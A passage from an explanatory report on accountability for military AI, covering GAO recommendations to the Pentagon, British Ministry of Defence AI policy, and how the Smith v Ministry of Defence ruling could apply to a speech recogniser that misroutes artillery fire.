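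The results by early December 2026 were modest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but agreement alone would not fill the seven posts. There was no public sign that an inspector general had opened the inquiry the three senators wanted. Such an inquiry could still be worthwhile. The Pentagon's inspector general had already found that the department defunded programmes meant to protect civilians and may have broken federal law by doing so, according to *Kelly, Warren, Colleagues Press Hegseth on Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts*, from Senator Kelly's office.

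### How British rules differ

Britain has a treaty obligation to follow Article 57. Its Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also requires human responsibility for AI-enabled systems to be clearly established. A 2024 directive, *JSP 936*, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. The American system is similar on paper, since GAO reports that designating such leads was among the first tasks the Pentagon completed. Neither country publishes error rates for the transcripts and summaries its headquarters use.

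In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the families of British soldiers killed in Iraq sued over equipment and training. In one claim, brought after a British tank fired on another, the family argued that the ministry should have provided better technology for telling friend from enemy. The Supreme Court let the negligence claims go to trial. It accepted that courts should not second-guess decisions made in battle, but thought they might be able to review choices about equipment and training, which were made far from the fighting and with time to think.

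Buying a recogniser without testing it on radio speech is that kind of choice. If a wrong digit had sent the shells onto a British platoon instead of a farmhouse, the soldiers' families could use *Smith* to sue the people who bought the software, without proving that the commander or the operator did anything wrong. The family in the farmhouse would have a much harder case, because the ruling concerned what a ministry owes its own soldiers.
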